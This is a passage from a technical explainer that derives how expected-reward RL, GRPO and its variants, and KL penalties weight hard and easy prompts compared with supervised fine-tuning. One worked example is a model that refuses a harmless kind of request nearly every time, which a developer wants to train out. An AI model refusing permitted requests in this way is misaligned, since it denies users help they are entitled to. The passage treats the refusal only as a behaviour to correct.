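Each power (1 − p)ᵏ is the chance that k sampled answers all fail. Maximising expected reward is the same as keeping only the first term. This is a good approximation at p = 0.9, where the first term is −0.1 and the full series sums to −0.105. At p = 0.01, however, the first term is −0.99 and the full series sums to −4.6. The omitted terms would have given hard prompts more weight.

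*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) shows that the REINFORCE gradient equals the gradient for imitating the model's own successful answers, multiplied by the success rate p. One could recover the full-sized gradient by sampling until the model succeeds and then running an SFT step on that answer, but at p = 0.01 this would take 100 samples on average.

The comparison with SFT is exact only when a single answer counts as correct. SFT raises the probability of one reference answer, while ∇log p raises the total probability of all correct answers and favours those the model already gives. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (2025) describes this as a bias towards already likely behaviour in on-policy training, which uses the model's own samples. If two correct answers have probabilities of 0.1 and 0.01, the expected update to the first answer's logit is ten times as large as the update to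 the second's.

### How long the climb takes

Small gradients matter because they persist. With small steps and a Jacobian of length 1, the two-answer model follows a differential equation. Under cross-entropy it is

dz/dt = 1 − p

and under expected reward it is

dz/dt = p(1 − p)

One unit of time t is ten steps at a learning rate of 0.1. Since p is the sigmoid of z, 1/(1 − p) equals 1 + exp(z), and 1/[p(1 − p)] equals exp(−z) + 2 + exp(z). Integrating these from a starting value z₀ to a final value z₁ gives the time needed:

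cross-entropy: (z₁ − z₀) + exp(z₁) − exp(z₀)

expected reward: exp(−z₀) − exp(−z₁) + 2(z₁ − z₀) + exp(z₁) − exp(z₀)

| Time to reach p = 0.9 | Cross-entropy | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| From p = 0.01 | 16 | 121 |
| From p = 0.0001 | 20 | about 10,000 |

The term exp(−z₀) accounts for nearly all of the difference. It equals (1 − p)/p, where p is the starting success rate, so it is 99 at p = 0.01 and 9,999 at p = 0.0001. As p falls, the time grows like 1/p under expected reward but only like log(1/p) under cross-entropy.

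Starting from p = 0.01, the RL model spends 108 of its 121 time units getting to p = 0.5, and 51 of those getting from 1% to 2%. The success rate rises at [p(1 − p)]² per unit of time, because the flat end of the sigmoid shrinks both the gradient and the resulting change in p. At p = 0.5 that rate is about 640 times what it is at p = 0.01. Cross-entropy instead spends most of its time above p = 0.5. It gets there in 56 steps, which is under 6 of these units, then takes about 10 more units to reach 0.9 as its error shrinks. *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) describes a "softmax gravity well" when optimising expected reward, where progress depends heavily on the starting point, and "softmax damping" when optimising log-probability, where convergence is slow.

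These times assume an exact gradient, which makes RL look faster than it is, because real training has only samples. They also assume that the model trains on one prompt in isolation, which makes RL look slower. For example, Heckel and colleagues used plain RLOO to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on arithmetic puzzles, and its success rate rose from about 2.5% to about 74%. An average of 2.5% can include some prompts with much higher success rates, and what the model learns on those can carry over to the hard ones through shared weights. The calculation is therefore a poor forecast for a whole dataset, but it is more relevant to a behaviour that the model almost never shows on any prompt.

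### When a bad answer gets reinforced

With three or more answers, the gradient can be worse than small. Averaging the one-sample formula over everything the model might sample shows that each answer's logit moves at a rate of

π(a) × A(a)

*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) gives a short proof. The formula implies that a rare answer moves slowly however good it is, and that a common answer moves up whenever it beats the model's average, even if a much better answer exists.

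*Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) studies an example with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. If the model gives the best answer 1% of the time, the second-best 94% and the worst 5%, its expected reward is 0.861. The best answer has the largest advantage, 0.139, but its logit rises at a rate of only 0.0014. The second-best answer has an advantage of 0.039, but its logit rises at a rate of 0.037, about 26 times as fast. The best answer's probability therefore falls at first, even with an exact gradient.

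The worst answer causes this by lowering the average that the second-best answer has to exceed. Near this point, the best answer's logit rises faster than the second-best's only if the model gives the best answer at least four times as often as the worst. Mei and Osband call the effect self-trapping. In their simulation, the model started with probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94 for the best, second-best and worst answers. Ordinary policy gradient moved it towards the second-best answer, and it took more than 7,000 iterations to escape.

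Cross-entropy with the best answer as its target can't fall into this trap, because it lowers every other answer's logit at every step.

### A ceiling set by the spread of rewards

Many rewards are grades and not simply right or wrong, so they have no single success rate. For these the relevant quantity is the reward spread, the standard deviation of the reward across the model's answers to one prompt. Razin and colleagues prove that

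‖∇J‖ ≤ 6 × L × γ × σ^(2/3)

The left side is the length of the parameter gradient for one prompt, and J is the expected reward on that prompt. L is the number of tokens in an answer. γ is the largest factor by which the Jacobian of the next-token logits can stretch a vector, across all positions and all possible beginnings of an answer. σ is the reward spread, and rewards lie between −1 and 1.

The proof uses a cut-off c to split the possible answers into two groups. An answer is ordinary if its reward is within c of the average and an outlier otherwise.

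Outliers can have large advantages, but Chebyshev's inequality limits their total probability to σ²/c². The gradient of one answer's log-probability has length at most 2Lγ, and two rewards differ by at most 2, so the outliers contribute at most 4Lγσ²/c².

Ordinary answers can be common, but their rewards are nearly equal. Subtracting the average reward doesn't change the gradient and leaves at most c per answer, so ordinary answers contribute at most 2Lγc. Setting c to σ^(2/3) makes both bounds proportional to σ^(2/3), and their constants, 4 and 2, add up to the 6.

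The bound on the gradient does not depend on the average reward. If a model's answers all earn close to 0.1, the bound is as low as if they all earned close to 0.9. It can also be low when the answers differ from each other. A model that spreads its probability over a thousand different wrong answers has high entropy, but its reward spread is zero. Razin and colleagues stress this case because language models rarely put nearly all their probability on one answer, so earlier results about near-deterministic policies seldom apply to them.

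The upper bound is loose. In the two-answer example at p = 0.01, with the two logits as the only weights, σ is about 0.1 and the bound is 1.29, while the true gradient has length 0.014. A large reward spread allows a large gradient but doesn't guarantee one, because the weights may be unable to separate good answers from bad.

The result extends to PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), an RL algorithm that takes several steps on each batch of sampled answers. PPO multiplies each advantage by the ratio between the answer's current probability and its probability when the model sampled it, and clips that ratio. At the start of each batch the ratio is 1, so the PPO gradient equals the ordinary policy gradient and has the same upper bound. On later steps, the two gradients can differ by at most 12Lγ/δ times the total variation distance between the current policy and the one that sampled the batch,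 where δ is the clipping range. With δ = 0.2 and a distance of 0.01, this already allows a difference of 0.6Lγ, so the guarantee is strong only while the two policies are very close.

Adam, the usual optimiser, doesn't remove the problem either, because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch. A prompt with almost no reward spread still contributes almost nothing compared with the others.

The theorem doesn't apply to SFT because SFT's answers come from a dataset. The proof subtracts the average reward, which is valid only if ∇log π(y) averages to zero, as it does over answers sampled from the model. Over reference answers, the average is the SFT update, which stays large as long as the model assigns those answers low probability.

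Razin and colleagues also prove a gap in training time between RL and SFT in a simplified case. A linear classifier that starts out wrong on an input needs time of at least order 1/σ² to classify it correctly with RL, and at most order log(1/σ) with SFT. For right-or-wrong rewards, σ² is proportional to p(1 − p), so these bounds agree with the 1/p and log(1/p) of the two-answer calculation.

A small initial gradient could grow quickly after a few steps, so it does not by itself prove that training is slow. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) rules out this rapid growth for language models in general when the reward variance is low. The higher derivatives of the objective are then small too, and the time to gain a fixed amount of reward grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. The proof covers the full RLHF objective, including its KL penalty.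 A policy can therefore learn slowly from a reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly, if the answers the policy is likely to produce get nearly equal scores.

### Reversing an established behaviour

Razin and colleagues say the spread is likely to be small when a task's text looks unlike the pretraining data, or when training is meant to reverse something the model already does. Unfamiliar text helps explain the equally bad answers in one of their datasets, which asks questions about a passage. The pretrained model often continued the passage instead of answering the question.

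Suppose that a model refuses a harmless kind of request 9,999 times in 10,000, and a developer wants it to help. The shortfall in reward is almost as large as it can be. But the refusals all earn the same reward, however they are worded, so RL doesn't reinforce any of them over the others. The expected gradient is 0.0001 in the two-answer version, and a training run that samples 16 answers per step would produce a helpful one about once every 625 steps. SFT on a written example of a helpful answer starts with a gradient of 0.9999.

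RL gets a larger gradient if the bad answers differ in quality. If half the refusals get a reward of 0.1 and the other half, which at least suggest where to find help, get 0.3, the standard deviation is 0.1 and the gradient makes the second kind more likely. But this improves the refusals without necessarily making help more likely, and Mei and Osband's example shows how a merely better answer can take probability away from the best one.

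In the two-answer model, RL alone needs about 10,000 time units to raise p from 0.0001 to 0.9. A short period of SFT before RL reduces the total to about 34 units. Training on cross-entropy takes about 7 units to raise p to 0.1, and training on expected reward then takes about 27 to raise it to 0.9. Razin and colleagues found a similar benefit in language models, where SFT on as little as 1% of the inputs was enough for RL to recover most of the reward it reached after a full SFT phase.

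## Derivation for groups of graded answers: how GRPO and its variants weight hard and easy prompts

Because the expected-reward gradient is so small on hard prompts, it matters a great deal how a training program rescales it. The best-known rescaling belongs to Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced for mathematical reasoning in 2024 and which became the usual method for training on verifiable rewards. GRPO samples a group of G answers to each prompt, often 8 or 16, and a program marks each one right or wrong. Each answer's advantage is then

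(reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Subtracting the mean is almost equivalent to using the RLOO baseline, which leaves the answer being scored out of the average. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that the two differ only by a factor of (G − 1)/G, which is the same for every prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation, however, changes how much each prompt counts.

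Suppose that k of the G answers are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. The mean is k/G and the standard deviation is

σ = √(k(G − k)) / G

Each correct answer therefore gets an advantage of √((G − k)/k), and each incorrect one gets −√(k/(G − k)). If one answer in eight is correct, its advantage is 2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each. In an even split, the advantages are 1 and −1. If all eight answers get the same mark, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (Implementations add a tiny constant to σ to avoid dividing zero by zero.)

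Standardising also makes the advantages independent of the scale of the rewards, which can have a large effect when rewards are graded. If four answers earn 0.50 and four earn 0.51, GRPO gives them advantages of −1 and 1, the same as if they had earned 0 and 1. Razin and colleagues proved an upper bound on the expected-reward gradient that shrinks like σ^(2/3). Dividing by σ turns this into σ^(−1/3), so the bound no longer forces the gradient to be small when rewards are close together. This helps if the small differences in reward are real, but if they are noise in the reward model, GRPO amplifies the noise.

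### The standard deviation as a multiplier

Let sᵢ be the score vector of answer i, meaning the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the weights. GRPO's update for one prompt is the average of advantage × score vector over the group. The k correct answers all have the same advantage, so together they contribute

(k/G) × √((G − k)/k) × s̄₊ = [√(k(G − k)) / G] × s̄₊

where s̄₊ is their mean score vector. The G − k incorrect answers contribute the same factor times −s̄₋. Adding the two gives

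update = [√(k(G − k)) / G] × (s̄₊ − s̄₋)

The factor in brackets is σ again. Bay and Yearick call this formula the group-standard-deviation identity. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025) had already published it in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* and credited it to earlier work. The difference s̄₊ − s̄₋ is a sample estimate of Suk and Duan's Gradient Gap.

Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", drops the division. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, proposed it along with a second change, which stops long wrong answers from getting a smaller penalty per token. Without the division every advantage is smaller by a factor of σ, so the multiplier becomes σ². For a group of eight:

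| Correct answers | Advantage if correct (GRPO) | Advantage if incorrect (GRPO) | GRPO multiplier, σ | Dr. GRPO multiplier, σ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |

In the two-answer example s̄₊ − s̄₋ is always 1, so the multiplier is the whole gradient.

In a real network, the size of the update depends on the length of the vector s̄₊ − s̄₋ as well as on the standard deviation σ, so Bay and Yearick's conclusion that σ is exactly the size of the update is too strong. A mean over one correct answer is noisier than a mean over four, which tends to make the vector longer in lopsided groups. If all the score vectors had the same length and were at right angles to each other, this would cancel the multiplier σ completely, because the squares of the standardised advantages always add up to G. A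 group with one correct answer would then produce as long an update as an evenly split group. Most of that length would be sampling noise, which would average out over many groups, so σ predicts the size of a prompt's expected update better than it predicts the size of any single update.

The identity also assumes right-or-wrong rewards and covers only the first step on each batch, before clipping has any effect, with no KL penalty.

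### Unanimous groups

When all the answers in a group get the same mark, the prompt contributes nothing, however large its error. The chance of this is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

With eight answers per group, the probability that all of them get the same grade is about 66% at p = 0.05, nearly always because every answer is wrong. It is 92% at p = 0.01 and less than 1% at p = 0.5. Using 64 answers lowers the probability at p = 0.05 to about 4%, but requires generating eight times as many answers.

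Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems that come with the success rate of Llama-3.1-8B over 64 attempts each. With groups of eight, the formula gives an average of 44% of problems with no gradient, and drawing groups directly from the recorded attempts gave 43%. With groups of 64, the formula still gives 17%. The model got 11.2% of the problems either always wrong or always right, and Bay and Yearick call these silent at every group size. Some of them would eventually yield a mixed group, though, because a problem with a true success rate of 1% would produce 64 straight failures about half the time.

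*DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, keeps GRPO's division but discards the unanimous groups. It uses dynamic sampling, which means it keeps sampling prompts until mixed groups fill the batch. Otherwise, as the model gets more prompts entirely right, fewer prompts in each batch supply any gradient and the batch average becomes noisier. A 32-billion-parameter model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 42 to 50 when the developers added dynamic sampling to its training. They added it after four other changes, so this doesn't show how much it would help alone.

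Dynamic sampling doesn't increase the relative weight of hard prompts. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that a fixed group size makes DAPO discard most hard prompts and concentrate on those of middling difficulty. This is accurate, but plain GRPO favours the same prompts, since the discarded groups had zero gradient anyway. If every prompt is equally likely to enter the pool, discarding those groups makes the average update larger and leaves the prompts' relative weights unchanged. Giving hard prompts more weight requires sampling more answers for them. Bay and Yearick calculate that 11 answers are enough to get 95% of the large-group gradient at p = 0.5, and 69 are needed at p = 0.05.

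They also compared the three methods in a simulation. It had 6,000 prompts with starting success rates drawn from Big-Math, each represented by a single logit, and ran for 150 steps with groups of eight answers. GRPO raised the average success rate of the initially hardest quarter to 0.99, and Dr. GRPO raised it to 0.88. DAPO was fastest but had to sample 3.5 times as many answers. At equal learning rates, GRPO's step is at least twice as large as Dr. GRPO's on every mixed group, so part of the gap could come from larger steps overall rather than extra weight on hard prompts. The simulated prompts also share no weights, so progress on easy ones can't spread to hard ones as it might in a language model.

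### One weight for each objective

The standard deviation in the identity depends on the luck of the sample. Averaging over many possible groups gives a simpler comparison. As the group grows, k/G approaches the success rate p, σ approaches √(p(1 − p)), and s̄₊ − s̄₋ approaches the Gradient Gap, which equals ∇p/[p(1 − p)]. GRPO's expected update therefore approaches

∇p / √(p(1 − p))

The division thus changes the size of a prompt's expected gradient but not its direction. *GradAlign* (Yang, Du and colleagues, 2026) proves that this also holds for finite groups when rewards are binary, and gives a counterexample for graded rewards.

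*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* writes the gradients of several objectives in this common form, w(p) × ∇p, where the weight w depends only on the success rate p. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, explain that each method maximizes an increasing function of p, and w is that function's slope. Plain expected reward maximizes p, so w is 1. GRPO maximizes approximately 2 arcsin √p, whose slope is 1/√(p(1 − p)). Maximum likelihood maximizes log p, whose slope is 1/p. If GRPO divided by the variance instead of the standard deviation, it would maximize roughly the log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)], whose slope is 1/[p(1 − p)].

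In the two-answer example ∇p is p(1 − p), so multiplying by w gives the gradient for z:

| Objective | w(p) | p = 0.01 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 1 | 0.0099 | 0.25 | 0.0099 |
| GRPO, very large groups | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | 0.0995 | 0.50 | 0.0995 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | between 1.8 and 2.65 | 0.026 | 0.46 | 0.026 |
| Log-odds | 1/[p(1 − p)] | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Maximum likelihood | 1/p | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

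Only the maximum-likelihood gradient, which equals the cross-entropy gradient 1 − p, keeps growing with the error. GRPO's gradient peaks at p = 0.5, like the expected-reward gradient, but falls more slowly on either side. GRPO also weights easy and hard prompts symmetrically. At p = 0.99 its large-group gradient is ten times that of maximum likelihood, so it gives more weight to prompts the model already answers correctly almost every time.

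The row for groups of eight shows how much of GRPO's extra weight on hard prompts disappears in practice. In theory, the weight grows without limit as p approaches 0. An appendix to *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) proves that it can't exceed √(G − 1) for a finite group of G answers. For eight answers that limit is 2.65, which is the advantage a correct answer gets when it is the only one in the group. The large-group weight at p = 0.01 would be 10.

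The cap greatly affects training time. With very large groups, and under the same idealised conditions as the earlier calculation for expected reward, the two-answer model follows dz/dt = √(p(1 − p)). Climbing from p = 0.01 to 0.9 takes about 25 time units, compared with 121 under expected reward and 16 under cross-entropy. Starting from p = 0.0001, it takes about 205, compared with roughly 10,000 under expected reward and 20 under cross-entropy. The time therefore grows like 1/√p, where p is the starting probability. With groups of eight, however, the climb from p = 0.0001 takes about 3,800 units. For very rare behaviour, GRPO with groups this small is only about 2.65 times as fast as plain expected reward.

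Maximum likelihood loses its advantage on hard prompts in the same way when it has to rely on samples. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* estimates its gradient by averaging the score vectors of the correct answers alone and making no update if there are none. With N samples, the expected weight is

w(p) = [1 − (1 − p)^N] / p

For N = 8 and p = 0.01, this is 7.7 instead of 100, and the gradient for z is 0.076 instead of 0.99. The gradient peaks at about p = 0.24 and shrinks for harder prompts. With 128 samples, the peak moves to about p = 0.04. In the paper's measurements on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, this estimator produced larger gradients on harder prompts, unlike GRPO.

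This limit holds for any advantages that depend only on which answers in the group were right. Davis and Recht show that w(p) is then a polynomial in p for any fixed group size, so it stays finite at p = 0 and w(p) × p(1 − p) goes to zero as p does. To keep the gradient large on harder and harder prompts, a program has to sample more answers or get a correct answer from another source, as SFT does.

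### What "difficulty bias" means

Liu and colleagues say that GRPO gives too much weight to very easy or very hard questions, which they call a question-level difficulty bias. *DisCO* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses the same term to mean that GRPO gives these questions too little weight. Both papers use the same arithmetic but measure the weight against different baselines.

Liu and colleagues treat Dr. GRPO as the neutral method because it follows ∇p, so a one-point rise in success rate counts equally on every prompt. With large groups, GRPO multiplies ∇p by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 4.6 at p = 0.05 and 2 at p = 0.5. By this measure, GRPO favours the hard prompt by a factor of 2.3.

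Li and colleagues instead think every question should contribute the full contrast between its correct and incorrect answers, which is the gradient of the log-odds. GRPO multiplies this contrast by √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.22 for a hard prompt with p = 0.05 and 0.5 for a prompt with p = 0.5, so the hard prompt gets less than half the weight. To test whether this weight slows learning, they removed it while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Without it, the share of questions the model always answered correctly rose faster, and the share it never answered correctly fell faster.

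They also say that Dr. GRPO reduces the imbalance without removing it, but on their own baseline it makes the relative imbalance worse. Dr. GRPO's weight on the contrast is p(1 − p), which is 0.0475 at p = 0.05 and 0.25 at p = 0.5. The hard prompt therefore gets 19% as much weight as the prompt at p = 0.5, compared with 44% under GRPO. Dr. GRPO's curve looks flatter only because all its values are smaller.

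GRPO therefore gives hard prompts more weight than expected reward does, but less than it gives prompts with success rates near 50% if their Gradient Gaps are comparable. On Big-Math, Bay and Yearick calculate that prompts with success rates below 10% or above 90% would supply 24.7% of the total gradient under large-group GRPO and 13.9% under Dr. GRPO. In their simulation with groups of eight, the shares were much closer, at 17.0% and 14.3%.

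Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Harder Is Better*, agree that GRPO neglects hard questions, and measure this by summing the absolute advantages in a group. The sum is 2√(k(G − k)), which for eight answers is 5.3 with one correct and 8 with four correct. They replace the standard deviation with the mean absolute deviation, the average distance of the rewards from their mean, which makes the sum equal to G in every mixed group. For right-or-wrong rewards, the update is then exactly half of s̄₊ − s̄₋, so this proposal also amounts to following the log-odds, except in unanimous groups. A further step gives harder questions extra weight.

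When only one answer in a group of eight is correct, its advantage is 2.65, but the other seven have advantages of only 0.38 in size. The average size is therefore 0.66, compared with 1 in an even split. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, says that very easy and very hard prompts get larger advantages than evenly split ones. In this example, that is true of the one correct answer but not of the group's average.

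*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate statistical problem that occurs even without the division. At p = 0.05, a correct answer's true advantage is 0.95. But any group of eight that contains a correct answer has a mean of at least 0.125, so the estimated advantage can't exceed 0.875, and it averages about 0.83. Correct answers to hard prompts therefore get too little credit. This particular shortfall is the factor of (G − 1)/G by which mean subtraction differs from RLOO. Over all groups, including unanimous ones, that factor scales every prompt's expected update equally, so a slightly higher learning rate would cancel it.

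Whether GRPO's weighting is a fault depends on the goal. If the goal is the highest average success rate, ∇p is the natural baseline, and GRPO departs from it. Davis and Recht see no reason to maximise another function of p instead, and point out that a model flexible enough to answer every question correctly would maximise all of them at once. A real run stops well before that, so the weights can still affect which prompts improve first. The effect on final scores may be small. Dai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, and it averaged 37.6% and 37.4% respectively on six benchmarks.

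## Derivation for KL penalties and ratio clipping: where the update is held back or cut to zero

All the RL gradients so far push the policy towards higher reward and differ only in how hard they push on each prompt. Many training programs also limit this push. A KL penalty lowers the objective when the policy moves away from a fixed reference model, usually the SFT model that RL starts from. Ratio clipping removes a token's gradient once its probability has moved far enough in the rewarded direction. With either one, the update can be zero while the model still gets most of its answers wrong.

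### The penalised objective and its optimum

For one prompt, the KL-regularised objective used in RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is

J_β = Σ π(y) r(y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref(y) is the probability that the reference model gives answer y, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another:

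KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Swapping them generally changes its value, because the sum weights each answer by its probability under the first distribution, which here is the policy.

Without the KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answers. Korbak, Perez and Buckley note in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) that this holds even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. In *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), Zhao gives the more practical reason that the penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text in the reward model's training data, where the scores are more reliable.

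To find the best policy with the penalty, put both terms under one sum:

J_β = −β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

The denominator inside the logarithm is the reference probability, reweighted by exp(r(y)/β). These reweighted values don't sum to one, so divide them by their total, Z, to get a proper distribution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Substituting this into the sum gives

J_β = β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

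Z depends on the reference model, the rewards and β, but not on the policy. The objective is therefore highest when KL(π ‖ π*) is zero, which happens only when π equals π*. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves the result this way, and Zhao gets the same optimum with a Lagrange multiplier.

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r(y)/β) as the evidence. If two answers have equal rewards, the ratio of their probabilities is the same as under the reference model. If their rewards differ, that ratio changes by a factor of exp(difference/β). With β = 0.02, a difference of 0.1 makes the higher-reward answer about 148 times more likely, relative to the other, than it was under the reference model.

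### Distance from a compromise

Since β log Z is a constant, the gradient is

∇J_β = −β ∇KL(π ‖ π*)

RL with a KL penalty therefore reduces the distance between the policy and π*, a compromise between staying close to the reference model and maximising reward. The behavioural error in this objective is that distance, so it can be zero even when the policy's reward is far below the maximum.

In terms of sampled answers, the same gradient is

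∇J_β = average over sampled y of [(r(y) − β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]) × ∇log π(y)]

This is the ordinary policy gradient with a penalised reward in place of the reward. At the optimum, the penalised reward is the same for every answer, so every advantage is zero, even though the original rewards may still differ widely.

In the two-answer example, let the rewards be 1 and 0, and let z_ref be the value of z under the reference model. The optimum is at

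z* = z_ref + 1/β

and the gradient for z is

p(1 − p) × [1 − β(z − z_ref)] = β × p(1 − p) × (z* − z)

The penalty has no effect when z equals z_ref, so a policy that starts as a copy of the reference model takes its first step as if there were no penalty.

Suppose the reference model gives the good answer 10% of the time. For right-or-wrong rewards, Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, derives the success rate at the optimum as

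p* = q exp(1/β) / [1 − q + q exp(1/β)]

where q is the reference model's success rate. With β = 0.5, exp(1/β) is 7.39, and p* is 0.739/1.639, or about 45%. With β = 0.1, exp(1/β) is about 22,000, and p* is 99.96%.

| Gradient for z, reference at 10% | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.0099 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.0099 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.0123 | 0.09 | 0.195 | 0.0032 |
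| β = 0.5 | 0.0218 | 0.09 | −0.025 | −0.024 |

With β = 0.5, the update is zero when 55% of the answers are still bad, and at p = 0.5 it makes good answers less likely. At p = 0.01, the policy has fallen below the reference model's 10%, so the penalty helps by pulling it back up.

The size of the KL penalty explains why the two values of β lead to such different results. Moving from 10% good answers to 100% raises the expected reward by 0.9 and adds a KL of −log 0.1, or 2.3. With β = 0.5, the penalty would be 1.15, more than the reward gained. With β = 0.1, it would be only 0.23.

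The same β can give very different optimal success rates for different prompts. With β = 0.5, the optimum is 7% if the reference model succeeds 1% of the time, and 88% if it succeeds half the time. Dymetman therefore suggests choosing a target success rate and calculating β from it. A target of 90% needs a β of about 0.23 if the reference model succeeds 10% of the time, and 0.45 if it succeeds half the time. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) gives a general condition for the optimum to put nearly all its probability on one kind of answer. If the reference model gives the best kind 10% of the time, a reward lead of 6.8β over every other kind is enough to raise that share to 99%.

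A KL penalty can therefore preserve behaviour that a developer wants to remove. If the reference is the earlier model that refuses a harmless request 9,999 times in 10,000, the best policy with β = 0.5 still refuses more than 99.9% of the time.

Some developers leave out the KL penalty. Dymetman notes that the DAPO and Dr. GRPO papers both recommend this, on the grounds that the penalty is too conservative for long chains of reasoning. Without the penalty, the error is again the shortfall in reward.

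### Why rare good answers get little push

A very bad policy gets a very small update, even though z* − z grows without limit as the policy gets worse, because the gradient also contains the factor p(1 − p). As p falls towards zero, z* − z grows only like log(1/p), while p(1 − p) shrinks like p, so their product shrinks to zero. With β = 0.1 and a reference at 10%, a policy at p = 0.0001 has a z that is 17 below the optimum, but its gradient is only 0.00017.

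The direction of the KL causes this. KL(π ‖ π*) weights each answer by the policy's own probability, so a good answer that the policy almost never gives contributes little, however likely it is under π*. The gradient is weighted the same way because it averages over answers sampled from the policy.

Swapping the two distributions gives KL(π* ‖ π), which weights answers by π*. Minimising it is the same as cross-entropy training with π* as a soft target, and the gradient for z is p* − p. At p = 0.0001 this is 0.9995, nearly 6,000 times as large as before. Korbak and colleagues point out that ordinary supervised training also minimises a KL in this direction, with the dataset in place of π*. As before, good answers to train on are hard to find when the policy almost never gives them.

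Lowering β doesn't solve the problem. In the refusal example, reducing β from 0.5 to 0.1 moves the optimum from 0.07% helpful answers to 69%, but the formula for π* doesn't give the time needed to reach that optimum. The policy starts at the reference model, so its first gradient is still 0.0001, the same as without a penalty. With small steps and a Jacobian of length 1, it needs roughly 11,000 time units to reach 50% helpful answers, compared with about 10,000 without the penalty.

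The direction of the KL also matters when there are many correct answers. In theory, π* keeps them in the same proportions as the reference model. But a real network may be unable to represent π*, and the parameter gradient can then reach zero at a different policy.

Dymetman demonstrates this with a tiny model. Each answer is a sequence of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and is correct if the first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 sequences are correct, and the reference model produces a correct one about 35% of the time. The policy conditions each token only on the one before it, so it can't compare the last token with the first. Training put 97% of the probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token when β = 0.2, and on just one sequence when β = 0.1. Repeating a token is an easy way for this policy to be correct, and a small β makes correctness matter much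 more than closeness to the reference.

Swapping the KL so that the reference model's correct answers were the target kept the same kind of policy far more varied, but only 39% of its answers were correct. Variety reduced accuracy this much because the policy was so limited. Dymetman presents the collapse onto a few answers as a likely tendency in larger models, not as a theorem.

A weak KL penalty can also cause such a collapse, whichever direction of the KL the program uses, because the penalty helps determine the target distribution and a weak one can leave that target concentrated on a few answers. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) disputes the common view that one direction favours a few answers while the other covers them all.

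### How the penalty enters the code

Like the expected reward, the KL has to be estimated from sampled answers. The simplest estimator, K1, is the log-ratio of one sampled answer:

K1 = log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]

The estimator's average over the policy's answers is exactly the KL. But *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that a correct estimate of the KL can still produce the wrong gradient, depending on where it is used in the program.

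One option is to put K1 in the reward. The program treats K1 as a constant, subtracts β × K1 from the answer's reward, and computes the policy gradient as usual. This gives the sampled formula for ∇J_β from earlier, so the expected gradient is correct. PPO-based RLHF usually adds the penalty this way.

The other option is to add β × K1 to the loss and let the software differentiate it. The reference model is fixed, so the derivative of K1 is ∇log π(y). Over the policy's own samples, ∇log π(y) averages to zero, which is also why the policy gradient can include a baseline. The expected gradient of the penalty is therefore zero for any β.

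The policy affects the KL by changing the log-ratio of each answer and how often each answer is sampled. The error arises because automatic differentiation can't differentiate through the sampling, so it misses the second effect. For K1, the gradient from the first effect averages to zero, so the whole expected gradient comes from the second.

Take the two-answer example at p = 0.5 with a reference at 10%. K1 is log(0.5/0.1), or 1.61, for the good answer and log(0.5/0.9), or −0.59, for the bad one. In the reward, these values give an average KL gradient for z of

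0.5 × 1.61 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (−0.59) × (−0.5) = 0.55

In the loss, the good answer gives a gradient of 0.5 and the bad answer gives −0.5, so the two cancel. Each update lowers the probability of whichever answer the policy sampled, regardless of the reference model. Raising β only adds noise, and Shah and colleagues found that training could become unstable.

GRPO usually puts a different estimator, K3, in the loss:

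K3 = ρ_ref − 1 − log ρ_ref, where ρ_ref = π_ref(y)/π(y)

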